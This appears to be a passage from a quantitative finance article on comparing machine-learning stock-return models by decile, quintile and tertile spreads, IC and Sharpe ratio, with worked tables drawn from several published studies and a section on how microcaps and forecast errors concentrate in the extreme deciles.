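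The return of a value-weighted quintile depends on the returns of its two deciles and on how much each decile is worth. Papers rarely report what the deciles are worth, so the quintile return usually can't be calculated from the published decile returns.

### Two models with the same decile spread

Suppose two invented models produce the following average returns, in percent a month.

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
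|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Model B | −0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Two forecasts can agree on the best and worst tenths of stocks but order the eight deciles between them in opposite ways. Both would have the same decile spread, say 3.0%, because the spread is the return of the top decile minus the return of the bottom one.

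| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decile spread (%) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Quintile spread (%) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Top three deciles minus bottom three (%) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Quintile / decile | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| IC, if the decile number is the forecast and σ is 15% | 0.051 | 0.012 |

An investor who holds only the top and bottom tenths would earn the same from either model before costs. One who also holds stocks from the next tenth on each side would earn almost three times as much from Model A as from Model B. Someone choosing between two stocks in the middle of the ranking would do better to pick the one Model B ranks lower.

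Real models are rarely as extreme as Model B, but comparing them by decile spread and by IC does give different results. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction*, report two networks with nearly equal decile spreads and clearly different ICs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks every day, buy the top 200 and sell the bottom 200. When they re-examined the code behind an earlier study of their own, the model with the lowest IC had the highest Sharpe ratio. This is weak evidence that the model was good at the extremes, because no model in their 2026 test over 500 trading days had a Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero. With so little measurable skill, both rankings of the models could be luck.

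Chen and colleagues respond by reporting the average return of every decile and the rank correlation between the decile numbers and those averages. That correlation is 1.00 for Model A and −0.02 for Model B. But it ignores how much the average return changes from one decile to the next, so a model whose averages rise by a hundredth of a point each time also scores 1.00.

### The three-layer network of Gu, Kelly and Xiu

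The three-layer network of Gu and colleagues has an equal-weighted decile spread of 3.27% a month, compared with 1.34% for their regression on three variables. The table gives the average returns behind those spreads, along with the network's forecasts, in percent a month for 1987 to 2016.

| Decile | Network, forecast | Network, return | Three-variable regression, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.31 | −0.92 | 0.11 |
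| 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 10 (highest) | 2.28 | 2.35 | 1.45 |

The network's returns rise from each decile to the next, so it ranks the deciles in the right order. But the steps from decile 1 to decile 2 (1.08 points) and from decile 9 to decile 10 (1.17 points) together make up 69% of the spread, compared with 40% under the normal benchmark.

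The paper does not report quintile spreads or ratios, but both can be calculated from its decile averages. The network's top two deciles average 1.77% and its bottom two −0.38%, so the quintile spread is about 2.15%, or 0.66 of the decile spread, compared with 0.80 for the benchmark. The top three deciles minus the bottom three give 1.59%, or 0.49 of the decile spread, compared with 0.66 for the benchmark. Both ratios are about midway between the benchmark's and those of a model that identifies only the top and bottom deciles.

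The same calculation for the other models gives the following ratios.

| Model | Decile spread (%) | Quintile / decile | Top three minus bottom three / decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal benchmark | | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Three-variable regression | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Partial least squares | 2.08 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Principal components regression | 2.45 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
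| Generalized linear model | 2.31 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Boosted trees | 2.14 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Network, 3 layers | 3.27 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Elastic net | 2.11 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The other four networks have quintile ratios between 0.64 and 0.66. Every model's ratio is below the benchmark, and the simplest regression's is closest to it. The elastic net has the lowest ratio, although it is a linear regression. This counts against the explanation that flexible models concentrate their skill at the extremes because they can learn unusual combinations of characteristics.

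The network's advantage over the three-variable regression shrinks as the spread includes more of the ranking. Its decile spread is 2.4 times as large as the regression's, its quintile spread is 2.0 times as large, and its spread between the top three and bottom three deciles is 1.9 times as large.

The benchmark formula can also be solved for the IC that each spread implies. If $\sigma$ is 15%, the network's decile spread implies an IC of 0.062, its quintile spread 0.051, and its top three deciles minus the bottom three 0.046. For the three-variable regression, the implied ICs are 0.025, 0.025 and 0.024. Inferring the network's skill across all stocks from its decile spread alone would therefore overestimate it.

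### A low ratio does not mean a bad middle

The network's forecasts rose by 1.16 points from decile 2 to decile 9, and actual returns rose by 1.02, which suggests that its ratio of 0.66 does not come from ranking the middle poorly. The network correctly forecast that most stocks would have similar returns, so there was little to earn from ranking them.

The forecasts account for part of the gap to the benchmark, since their quintile ratio is 0.72. They bunch in the middle and stretch out at the ends more than a bell curve would. The gaps at the ends were even larger in the actual returns. The network forecast that the bottom decile would return 0.53 points less than decile 2, and it returned 1.08 points less. The network forecast that the top decile would beat decile 9 by 0.90 points, and the actual difference was 1.17 points.

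The ratio therefore shows where the differences in return lie, but not whether the model failed to find differences in the middle or there were none to find. Telling these apart requires comparing the model with another on the same stocks. If the second model produces a wider gap in return between deciles 9 and 2, the first one missed some of the differences there.

Microcaps, the tiniest companies, account for most of the jump in returns at the top of the ranking but not for the drop at the bottom. When Gu and colleagues leave them out, the average return of the network's top decile falls from 2.35% to 1.37%, while that of the bottom decile changes only from −0.92% to −0.82%. The quintile ratio rises to 0.69, still well below the benchmark.

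### Tails of the ranking and tails of returns

The top and bottom deciles are the tails of the ranking, which hold the stocks with the highest and lowest forecasts. They are different from the tails of a stock's return distribution, which are the rare months when the stock soars or crashes. A stock can be in the top decile because its forecast return is 2% instead of 1%, without any prediction of an extreme month.

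Baruník, Hronec and Tobek (2025), in *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks*, separated the two in an experiment. Their network forecasts 37 quantiles of each stock's return over the next 22 trading days, about a month, instead of one expected return. The 0.01 quantile is the return the stock has a 1% chance of falling below, the 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.99 quantile is the return it has a 1% chance of beating. They trained the network on US data starting in 1973, and the test covers 1995 to 2018.

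Each row of the table shows the equal-weighted decile spread for US stocks ranked on a single quantile of the return distribution, and the rows differ only in which quantile was used. A t-statistic is the average spread divided by its standard error, and values below about 2 are compatible with a true average of zero.

| Quantile used for sorting | Spread (% a month) | t-statistic | Volatility of the long leg (%) | Volatility of the short leg (%) |
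|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 12.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.48 | 12.87 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3.36 | 2.58 | 11.68 |
| 0.5 | 4.70 | 8.25 | 5.60 | 10.17 |
| 0.6 | 5.56 | 9.41 | 8.70 | 8.35 |
| 0.7 | 4.90 | 6.57 | 11.16 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 13.35 | 2.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 13.09 | 2.75 |

The large spreads come from sorting on the centre of the distribution, while sorting on the extreme quantiles gives small spreads that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

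The volatility columns suggest that this happens because the extreme quantiles mostly rank stocks by volatility, in opposite directions. Suppose one stock has an expected return of 1% and a volatility of 5% a month, and another has an expected return of 2% and a volatility of 20%. If their returns are normally distributed, their 0.01 quantiles are about −11% and −45%, so a sort on that quantile puts the more volatile stock at the bottom. Their 0.99 quantiles are about 13% and 49%, so a sort on that quantile puts it at the top. In the portfolios, too, the short leg is the volatile one in the 0.01 sort, and the long leg is in the 0.99 sort. At the 0.6 quantile, the two legs are about equally volatile and differ mostly in expected return.

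These are equal-weighted returns before trading costs, in a sample that includes any stock priced above $1, so they are far higher than a large investor could earn. Baruník and colleagues also ran the sorts on a liquid sample averaging 1,167 US stocks a month. The spread in that sample is 2.21% a month at the median and −0.23% at the 0.99 quantile.

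## Can quintile and tertile spreads change the verdict on two models?

Wong and colleagues compare two networks with nearly equal decile spreads, 2.39% and 2.41% a month, but quintile spreads of 1.75% and 1.90% a month. They conclude that the second network is better at ranking stocks in the middle of the list.

### A network that adapts every month

The first network, DNN (deep neural network), copies the three-layer network of Gu and colleagues. Wong and colleagues refit it every December on all past months at once. This approach works best if the link between company characteristics and returns stays much the same for decades.

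The second network, OES (for online early stopping), is their own design. It has the same three layers and the same 168 inputs (94 company characteristics and 74 industry markers), but it learns from one month at a time, so it can adapt as the relationship between the inputs and returns changes.

One month of returns is mostly noise, and a network that trains on it for too long memorizes the noise. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which reduces the network's errors a little, so the number of steps controls how much the network takes from each month. At the end of each month, OES sets that number in three stages:

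1. Train on the month before last, and find the number of steps that would have given the best forecasts for the month just ended.
2. Average that number with the best numbers from all earlier months.
3. Train on the month just ended for the average number of steps, then forecast the next month.

If the link drifted slowly, each month's data would help the network predict the next month, but if it changed direction every month, the best number of update steps would be zero.

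The test covers 1987 to 2016. The table shows average forecasts and average returns by decile, in percent a month, with stocks weighted equally within each decile.

| Decile | DNN, forecast | DNN, return | OES, forecast | OES, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.59 | −0.47 | −3.53 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −1.96 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.34 | 0.48 |
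| 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 2.89 | 1.42 |
| 10 (highest) | 2.33 | 1.92 | 4.25 | 1.91 |

The extreme deciles earned almost the same returns under both networks, but OES separated the stocks in the deciles in between more clearly. From decile 3 to decile 7, returns rose by 0.77 points under OES and 0.31 points under DNN.

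OES is much worse at forecasting the size of returns. It forecast a gap of 7.78 points between the extreme deciles, more than three times the actual gap. The usual measures therefore disagree about which network is better:

| Measure | DNN | OES | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample R² (%) | 0.22 | −2.48 | DNN |
| IC (%) | 3.82 | 4.53 | OES |
| Decile spread (% a month) | 2.39 | 2.41 | Tie |
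| Sharpe ratio of the decile spread | 1.63 | 0.83 | DNN |
| Quintile spread (% a month) | 1.75 | 1.90 | OES |

### What happens as the cutoff widens

Wong and colleagues mention tertile spreads but do not report any. The table shows wider spreads calculated from their equal-weighted decile returns, with three deciles in each group to approximate a tertile. Each spread is the average of the gaps in its row and the rows above.

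| Pair of deciles | Gap, DNN | Gap, OES | Share of stocks in each group | Spread, DNN | Spread, OES | OES minus DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 2.39 | 2.41 | 10% | 2.39 | 2.41 | 0.02 |
| 9 and 2 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 20% | 1.75 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 30% | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| 7 and 4 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 40% | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.29 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.25 |

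OES leads in every pair of deciles, so its advantage grows as the groups take in more of the ranking. Its spread is 1% larger than DNN's at the decile cutoff, 9% larger at the quintile cutoff and 20% larger when each group holds three deciles. Its IC is 19% higher, so in this comparison the three-decile spread comes closest to the gap in IC.

Under the normal benchmark, the quintile spread is 0.80 times the decile spread, and the three-decile spread is 0.66 times the decile spread. OES also comes close to this benchmark, with ratios of 0.79 and 0.65. The ratios are 0.73 and 0.55 for DNN, whose skill is more concentrated at the ends of the ranking.

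### How strong is the evidence for OES?

The case for OES depends on small differences in average returns, and the returns are volatile. Wong and colleagues do not report standard errors for the spreads, but their Sharpe ratios imply them. If $\bar S$ is the average monthly spread and $SR$ its annual Sharpe ratio, the monthly volatility and the standard error over 360 months are

$$\sigma_S=\frac{\sqrt{12}\,\bar S}{SR},\qquad SE=\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{360}}.$$

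DNN's decile spread has a volatility of 5.1% a month and a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. For OES, the figures are 10.1% and 0.53 percentage points. The standard errors are calculated as if monthly returns were independent.

The quintile spreads differ by only 0.15 points. Whether that could be luck depends on the standard error of the difference, which is smaller if the two spreads tend to rise and fall together. With $\rho$ as the correlation between them,

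$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\rho\,SE_1SE_2}\;\ge\;|SE_1-SE_2|.$$

The volatility of the quintile spreads is unknown. If it is three quarters of the volatility of the decile spreads, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.34 points with a correlation of one half, and 0.20 points if the two spreads were perfectly correlated. The gap of 0.15 points, which Wong and colleagues do not test, would therefore be less than one standard error.

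Other evidence does favour OES. It had the higher IC in all three versions of the test, although these are not independent confirmations because the versions share most of their stocks and months. In one version, Wong and colleagues gave both networks the full 920 inputs that Gu and colleagues had used, and the IC was 3.51% for DNN and 4.22% for OES.

The tie in decile spreads is fragile. In the same version, a change of inputs lowered DNN's spread from 2.39% to 1.83% and OES's from 2.41% to 2.10%. DNN's drop of 0.56 points is almost four times the quintile gap between the networks. DNN's spread also differs from that of the network it imitates, for which Gu and colleagues reported 3.27% with 920 inputs.

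### Why the Sharpe ratios disagree

An investor who had to choose one of the two decile portfolios would probably have preferred DNN's, which had almost the same average return and half the volatility.

Better ranking in the middle is unlikely to close that gap. To match DNN's Sharpe ratio of 1.63, the quintile spread of OES would need a volatility of about 4.0% a month, 60% below that of its decile spread, while its average return is only 21% lower. DNN's Sharpe ratio might also change at the quintile cutoff, but Wong and colleagues do not report quintile Sharpe ratios for either network.

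The quintile spread therefore supports only the claim that OES separated the average returns of middle-ranked stocks more clearly, not the claim that OES made the better portfolio.

DNN's high Sharpe ratio does not settle which model is better either, because it depends on the smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade. For their third version, Wong and colleagues removed every stock below the 5th percentile of market value on the NYSE, which left more than 2,600 stocks on average. They also trained the networks on relative returns with the most extreme values trimmed.

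| Measure | DNN, all stocks | OES, all stocks | DNN, smallest removed | OES, smallest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC (%) | 3.82 | 4.53 | 5.74 | 6.05 |
| Decile spread (% a month) | 2.39 | 2.41 | 1.69 | 2.41 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.63 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

With all stocks, the IC separates the networks but the decile spread does not. Without the smallest stocks, the ICs are within about 5% of each other, while the decile spread of OES is 43% larger than DNN's. So the first comparison does not show that decile spreads generally hide differences that wider measures reveal.

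DNN ranked stocks more accurately on average, with its IC rising by half, but its decile spread fell by 0.70 points. Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller spread to the absence of microcaps, although the change in training could also have contributed.

DNN's portfolio also became more volatile, with an implied monthly standard deviation of 8.5%. Wong and colleagues trace its worst losses to the recoveries after the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, when the stocks in its bottom decile rebounded sharply. OES adjusted to the recoveries faster.

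The gap of 0.72 points between the decile spreads is more convincing than the quintile gap in the full sample, but it is still uncertain. The implied standard errors of the two decile spreads are 0.45 and 0.54 points. If the spreads have a correlation of one half, the gap is about 1.4 times its standard error.

The two networks could also be combined. Their forecasts had an average correlation of only 35.9% in this sample, so each contained information the other lacked. When Wong and colleagues averaged the forecasts, the IC rose to 6.29%, the decile spread to 2.60% and the Sharpe ratio to 0.96, higher than for either network alone.

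### Networks that separate at the extremes

In what looks like the opposite case, Peng and Wang's deep networks with and without shortcuts earn similar returns in the middle deciles but very different returns in the top and bottom deciles.

Their experiment tests whether shortcuts, which carry the output of earlier layers forward, help a network benefit from extra layers. If $h_{d-1}$ is the output of one layer, an ordinary network and a network with shortcuts compute the next output as

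$$h_d=g_d(h_{d-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_d=h_{d-1}+g_d(h_{d-1}).$$

In an ordinary network, every new layer has to reproduce whatever was useful in the layer before. With a shortcut, $g_d$ can be zero if the new layer has nothing to add, and the deeper network then gives the same forecasts as the shallower one.

Peng and Wang built 74 pairs of networks with between one and twenty layers. Some kept the same number of units in every layer, while others narrowed in up to four stages, from 32 units to 4. The two networks in a pair differ only in their shortcuts. They use the same 161 inputs, training method and US stocks. Each forecast averages ten training runs with different random starts. The test covers February 1987 to December 2023 and uses value-weighted deciles.

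The table gives average monthly returns for the deep networks, those with 11 to 20 layers.

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts (%) | −0.15 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| With shortcuts (%) | −1.41 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The two rows differ by at most 0.13 points in deciles 4 to 7, but by 1.26 points in decile 1 and 0.90 in decile 10. Peng and Wang conclude that shortcuts mainly help a network identify the best and worst stocks.

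Using quintile or tertile spreads shrinks the difference between the two models but does not change the verdict. These wider spreads, shown in the next table, are approximate because they average value-weighted deciles as if every decile had the same total market value.

| Measure | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio of the decile spread | 0.89 | 2.07 | 2.3 |
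| Decile spread (% a month) | 1.33 | 3.48 | 2.6 |
| Quintile spread (% a month) | 1.05 | 2.56 | 2.4 |
| Top three deciles minus bottom three (% a month) | 0.86 | 2.02 | 2.4 |

The difference between the two models' monthly long-short returns falls from 2.15 percentage points with one decile in each group to 1.16 with three, but their ratio barely changes. If the stocks in deciles 2 and 9 had twice the total market value of those in deciles 1 and 10, the quintile spreads would be about 0.95% and 2.24%, and the ratio would still be 2.4.

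Peng and Wang also measured the whole ranking. For every pair of stocks, they took the return of the one that the model ranked higher minus the return of the other, then averaged over all pairs and halved the result. With $N$ stocks, and $q_i$ as the place of stock $i$ counted from the bottom of the ranking, this equals

$$V=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\,(2q_i-N-1)\,R_i.$$

Each stock's weight grows in even steps with its distance from the middle of the ranking. The result is 0.28% a month without shortcuts and 0.68% with them, a ratio of 2.4 again.

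The networks with shortcuts do better in the middle deciles as well as at the extremes. Their returns rise by 0.47 points from decile 4 to decile 7, nearly twice the 0.25-point rise in the other row. The two rows look alike there because both increases are small.

The table averages the decile spreads of the ten deep designs for each shape, so the averages combine networks that work with networks that have failed. Among the forty deep designs without shortcuts, fourteen have a decile spread below 0.5% a month, including eight with a negative spread. Nearly all of these fourteen narrow to 8 or 4 units.

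| Units in successive layers | Without shortcuts (% a month) | With shortcuts (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 throughout | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| 32, then 16 | 1.92 | 3.43 |
| 32, 16, then 8 | 0.39 | 3.58 |
| 32, 16, 8, then 4 | 0.22 | 3.58 |

When a network barely ranks stocks, all ten deciles sorted on its forecasts earn similar returns. Averaging it with a working network makes returns more similar across the deciles, which helps explain why the ratio between the two groups' spreads is about the same at every cutoff. For networks that keep 32 units throughout, the shortcuts add only 0.55 points to the decile spread.

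The evidence for the overall difference is much stronger than for DNN and OES. The volatilities that Peng and Wang report imply standard errors of about 0.21 and 0.28 points for the two decile spreads, while the gap between them is 2.15 points. The difference in Sharpe ratios is also statistically significant at the 1% level, even without the smallest 20% of stocks.

Peng and Wang's other main claim, that extra layers improve a network with shortcuts, depends on smaller differences. From the shallow networks (one to five layers) to the deep ones, the decile spread rises from 3.36% to 3.48%. The approximate quintile spread rises by 0.05 points, and so does the spread between the top three and bottom three deciles. Peng and Wang find that the Sharpe ratio rises significantly, but the deep networks' average return is only slightly higher at any cutoff.

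### When a wider cutoff reverses the verdict

A wider cutoff can change which model wins only if the model with the smaller decile spread makes up the whole difference in the inner pairs of deciles. The networks with shortcuts have the larger gap between deciles in all five pairs, so they have the higher average return at every cutoff.

The winner does change in the published results of Gu and colleagues. Their three-layer network has a decile spread of 3.27%, against 2.41% for OES. The table gives the spreads of both networks at wider cutoffs, again in percent a month with equal weights.

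| Deciles in each group | Network of Gu and colleagues | OES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.57 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.32 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

At the decile cutoff, the network of Gu and colleagues leads OES by 0.86 points and looks far superior. That lead shrinks to almost nothing once each group holds three deciles, so a tertile spread would make the two models look equal. OES then moves ahead, but by too little to show that it is better. The models also come from different research teams and use different inputs, although both teams tested US stocks from 1987 to 2016.

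The ranking of two networks from the same study can also reverse if their decile spreads are close enough. With eleven layers of 32 units, Peng and Wang's network has a decile spread of 3.18% with shortcuts and 3.14% without them. The approximate quintile spreads are 2.37% with shortcuts and 2.38% without, and the spreads between the top three and bottom three deciles are 1.88% and 1.96%. These differences are all less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they give no reason to prefer either network.

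The two models in that pair also differ in their long and short legs. The network without shortcuts has the higher return in the top decile (2.04% compared with 1.66%), but the one with shortcuts is better at picking stocks to short, since its bottom decile has the lower return (−1.52% compared with −1.10%). The spreads don't show this difference because they are nearly equal at every cutoff.

The gaps are most informative when returns do not rise steadily with the forecast. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on trading research, the second or third decile earned the most in 2024 for six of the nine AI models, and returns fell towards the top decile. The decile spreads of these six ranged from −0.105% to +0.047% a day. Some groups earned 0.24% to 0.33% a day, so a spread near zero here does not show that the scores were unrelated to returns. These results cover a single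 year, so part of the pattern may be chance.

Reporting only the IC would not solve the problem. *Towards Financial World Modeling* (2026) prefers the IC to the Sharpe ratio because the Sharpe ratio also depends on how the researcher builds the portfolio, including the cutoff and the weights. In its tests, such choices could change the Sharpe ratio substantially more than replacing the forecasting model did. That is a good reason to compare forecasts by IC, but across 38 runs in *Quant-Arena*, the rank IC was almost unrelated to the profit of a portfolio that held the 75 highest-ranked stocks.

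*Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, the study of Tokyo stocks, reports the returns of all ten deciles as well as the IC. It argues that a signal with a high IC should not be used to build a portfolio of the highest- and lowest-ranked stocks unless returns rise steadily across the deciles. Decile returns also show where in the ranking two models differ, which a spread at one cutoff does not. DNN and OES differ in the middle, while Peng and Wang's networks differ throughout.

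## Which stocks end up in the extreme deciles?

The top and bottom deciles tend to hold small companies with volatile, thinly traded shares whose value is hard to judge. A model can therefore produce a large decile spread by ranking these stocks well, even if it ranks large companies poorly.

### How a stock gets an extreme forecast

A model calculates its forecast from a company's characteristics, so only a company with unusual characteristics can get an unusual forecast. All the models that Gu and colleagues tested relied mainly on recent price movements, volatility, and liquidity (how easily investors can trade the shares).

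If nothing else changes, a company that shrinks from the median size to the 20th percentile gets a forecast about 2.4 percentage points a year higher in their three-layer network. A stock whose volatility rises from the median to the 80th percentile gets a forecast about 3.0 points a year lower. Those shifts are 0.20 and 0.25 points a month, while the top decile's average forecast is about one point a month above that of the middle deciles, so a stock usually needs several unusual characteristics at once to reach either end of the ranking.

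Volatile stocks can end up in either extreme decile because the most important input is last month's return. A stock with a volatility of 20% a month falls by 30% or more about once in fifteen months, while such a fall is almost unheard of for a stock with a volatility of 8%. Volatile stocks therefore often have extreme past returns, whether high or low. The network also predicts that price moves will reverse most strongly among small stocks, which moves them further towards the extreme deciles.

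### Volatility is highest at both ends

The table shows the monthly volatility of value-weighted deciles, in percent. The first two rows come from Gu and colleagues. The third comes from Peng and Wang, who tested deep networks with shortcuts on data to 2023.

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 7.69 | 6.16 | 5.18 | 4.51 | 4.26 | 4.46 | 4.56 | 5.13 | 5.93 | 7.51 |
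| Three-variable regression | 5.90 | 4.65 | 4.43 | 4.32 | 4.57 | 5.03 | 5.18 | 5.29 | 5.47 | 5.88 |
| Deep networks with shortcuts | 8.71 | 6.99 | 5.51 | 4.77 | 4.55 | 4.56 | 4.78 | 5.19 | 5.95 | 8.17 |

In all three rows, volatility is higher in the extreme deciles than in the middle ones, and the difference is larger for the networks. Most of a decile's volatility comes from movements that its stocks share, because news about individual companies largely cancels out. Stocks in the extreme deciles respond more strongly to those shared movements than stocks in the middle.

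Buying the top decile and selling the bottom one cancels some of this shared movement. The four-layer network's decile spread has a volatility of 5.80% a month, less than either leg. That implies a correlation of about 0.71 between the legs. If they were uncorrelated, the spread's volatility would be 10.7%, so the portfolio is much riskier in periods when its two legs stop moving together.

### Forecasting errors collect at the ends

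Sorting on forecasts also selects for forecasting errors. Write the forecast for stock $i$ as

$$\hat\mu_i=\mu_i+e_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the stock's true expected return and $e_i$ is the model's error. Suppose the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true values. A forecast can then be very high because the expected return is high, because the error is positive, or both. The top decile collects more than its share of positive errors, and the bottom decile more than its share of negative ones.

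If expected returns and errors follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma_e$, the average true value behind a given forecast is

$$E[\mu_i\mid\hat\mu_i]=\bar\mu+k\,(\hat\mu_i-\bar\mu),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

For example, if both standard deviations are one percentage point a month, $k$ is one half and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The gap between the top and bottom deciles' forecasts is then 3.51 × 1.41, or about 5.0 points, but the actual gap will average only 2.5 points.

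Errors are probably larger for small, volatile companies, because their past returns are noisier and a model can learn less from them. If $\sigma_e$ is two points for such a company, $k$ falls to 0.2. These companies then reach the extreme deciles more often, and their forecasts there are the most exaggerated.

The standard shallow networks in Peng and Wang's test, which follow the design of Gu and colleagues, forecast a gap of 5.71% a month between the extreme deciles. The actual gap was 1.86%. Nearly all the exaggeration was at the ends:

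| Decile | Average forecast (%) | Average return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −2.74 | −0.56 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 (highest) | 2.98 | 1.30 |

In the value-weighted tests by Gu and colleagues, nine of the twelve models forecast a larger return gap between the top and bottom deciles than the one that followed. The exceptions were the random forest and the networks with three and four layers. Training methods that pull forecasts towards the average can offset the selection effect, but pulling too hard makes the forecasts understate the gap.

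The effect changes which stocks are in the portfolio, but it does not inflate the decile spread, because researchers calculate the spread from returns in later months. Shrinking each forecast according to its reliability would move stocks with doubtful forecasts towards the middle, but that requires estimating how reliable each forecast is.

### Winners that lose and losers that win

Individual stocks in the extreme deciles vary widely, which group averages don't show. In *Bimodal Characteristic Returns and Predictability Enhancement via Machine Learning*, Han sorted US stocks from 1955 to 2016 by their momentum and, separately, by their return in the following month. Stocks with high momentum were most likely to land in the highest tenth of returns and next most likely to land in the lowest tenth. The pattern was even clearer for stocks with low momentum, which were most likely to land in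 the lowest tenth and next most likely to land in the highest.

Han found similar patterns when he sorted stocks by beta, company size and the ratio of book value to market value. He also found them in the top and bottom groups of a neural network that he trained to predict each stock's return decile.

He calls the pattern bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks, but volatility alone can produce it. Suppose a stock's returns follow a bell curve twice as wide as the one for all stocks in the market. The stock will land in the top decile 26% of the time, in the bottom decile 26% of the time, and in each of the two middle deciles only about 5% of the time. The distribution of its rank therefore has two peaks, even though the distribution of its returns has one.

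This matters for models that predict a stock's most likely return group instead of its average return. In Han's example, stock A has a 55% chance of a high return and a 45% chance of a low one. Stock B has a 45% chance of a high return and a 55% chance of a medium one. A model that ranks stocks by their most likely group puts A above B, although B has the higher average return and less risk.

Han therefore re-ranked stocks using all of his network's probabilities. With only past returns as inputs, the value-weighted decile portfolio reached a Sharpe ratio of up to 1.34 between 1975 and the start of 2017, compared with 0.61 for ordinary momentum. Adding company size as an input raised its average return to 35% a year and its Sharpe ratio above 1.6. A portfolio of only the top and bottom 1% of stocks earned 82% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.88. The Sharpe ratio rose much less than the return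 because volatility also roughly doubled.

### Results without the smallest companies

Microcaps make up a large share of the stocks in these tests. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker's *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* reports an average of 5,320 stocks a month in 1987, 64% of them microcaps. By 2017 the microcap share had fallen to 39%.

Gu and colleagues repeated their equal-weighted test without them. The table shows the effect on five of their models.

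| Model | Spread, all stocks (% a month) | Spread, no microcaps (% a month) | Sharpe ratio, all stocks | Sharpe ratio, no microcaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 1.34 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Partial least squares | 2.08 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Random forest | 2.38 | 1.86 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Elastic net | 2.11 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Four-layer network | 3.33 | 2.26 | 2.45 | 1.69 |

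Removing microcaps barely reduces the simple regression's decile spread but cuts the network's by about a third. The network is still clearly better, but its lead over the regression shrinks from 1.99 to 0.94 points a month, so about half of its advantage came from microcaps. Removing small stocks also cut the decile spread of DNN, the network that Wong and colleagues compared with their own.

Avramov and colleagues also removed financially weak companies. They used the forecasts of a three-layer network for 1987 to 2017 and weighted stocks equally. The alphas in the table adjust for six common factors.

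| Stocks in the sort | Average number in 2017 | Bottom decile (% a month) | Top decile (% a month) | Spread (% a month) | Alpha (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,255 | −0.12 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| No microcaps | 3,213 | 0.27 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1,385 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Rated companies, none near a downgrade | 1,274 | 1.10 | 1.77 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

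Excluding microcaps halves the spread, a drop of 1.23 points, and the six factors account for most of what remains. The spread of Gu and colleagues' three-layer network fell by a similar 1.08 points, although the two teams' spreads differ in size.

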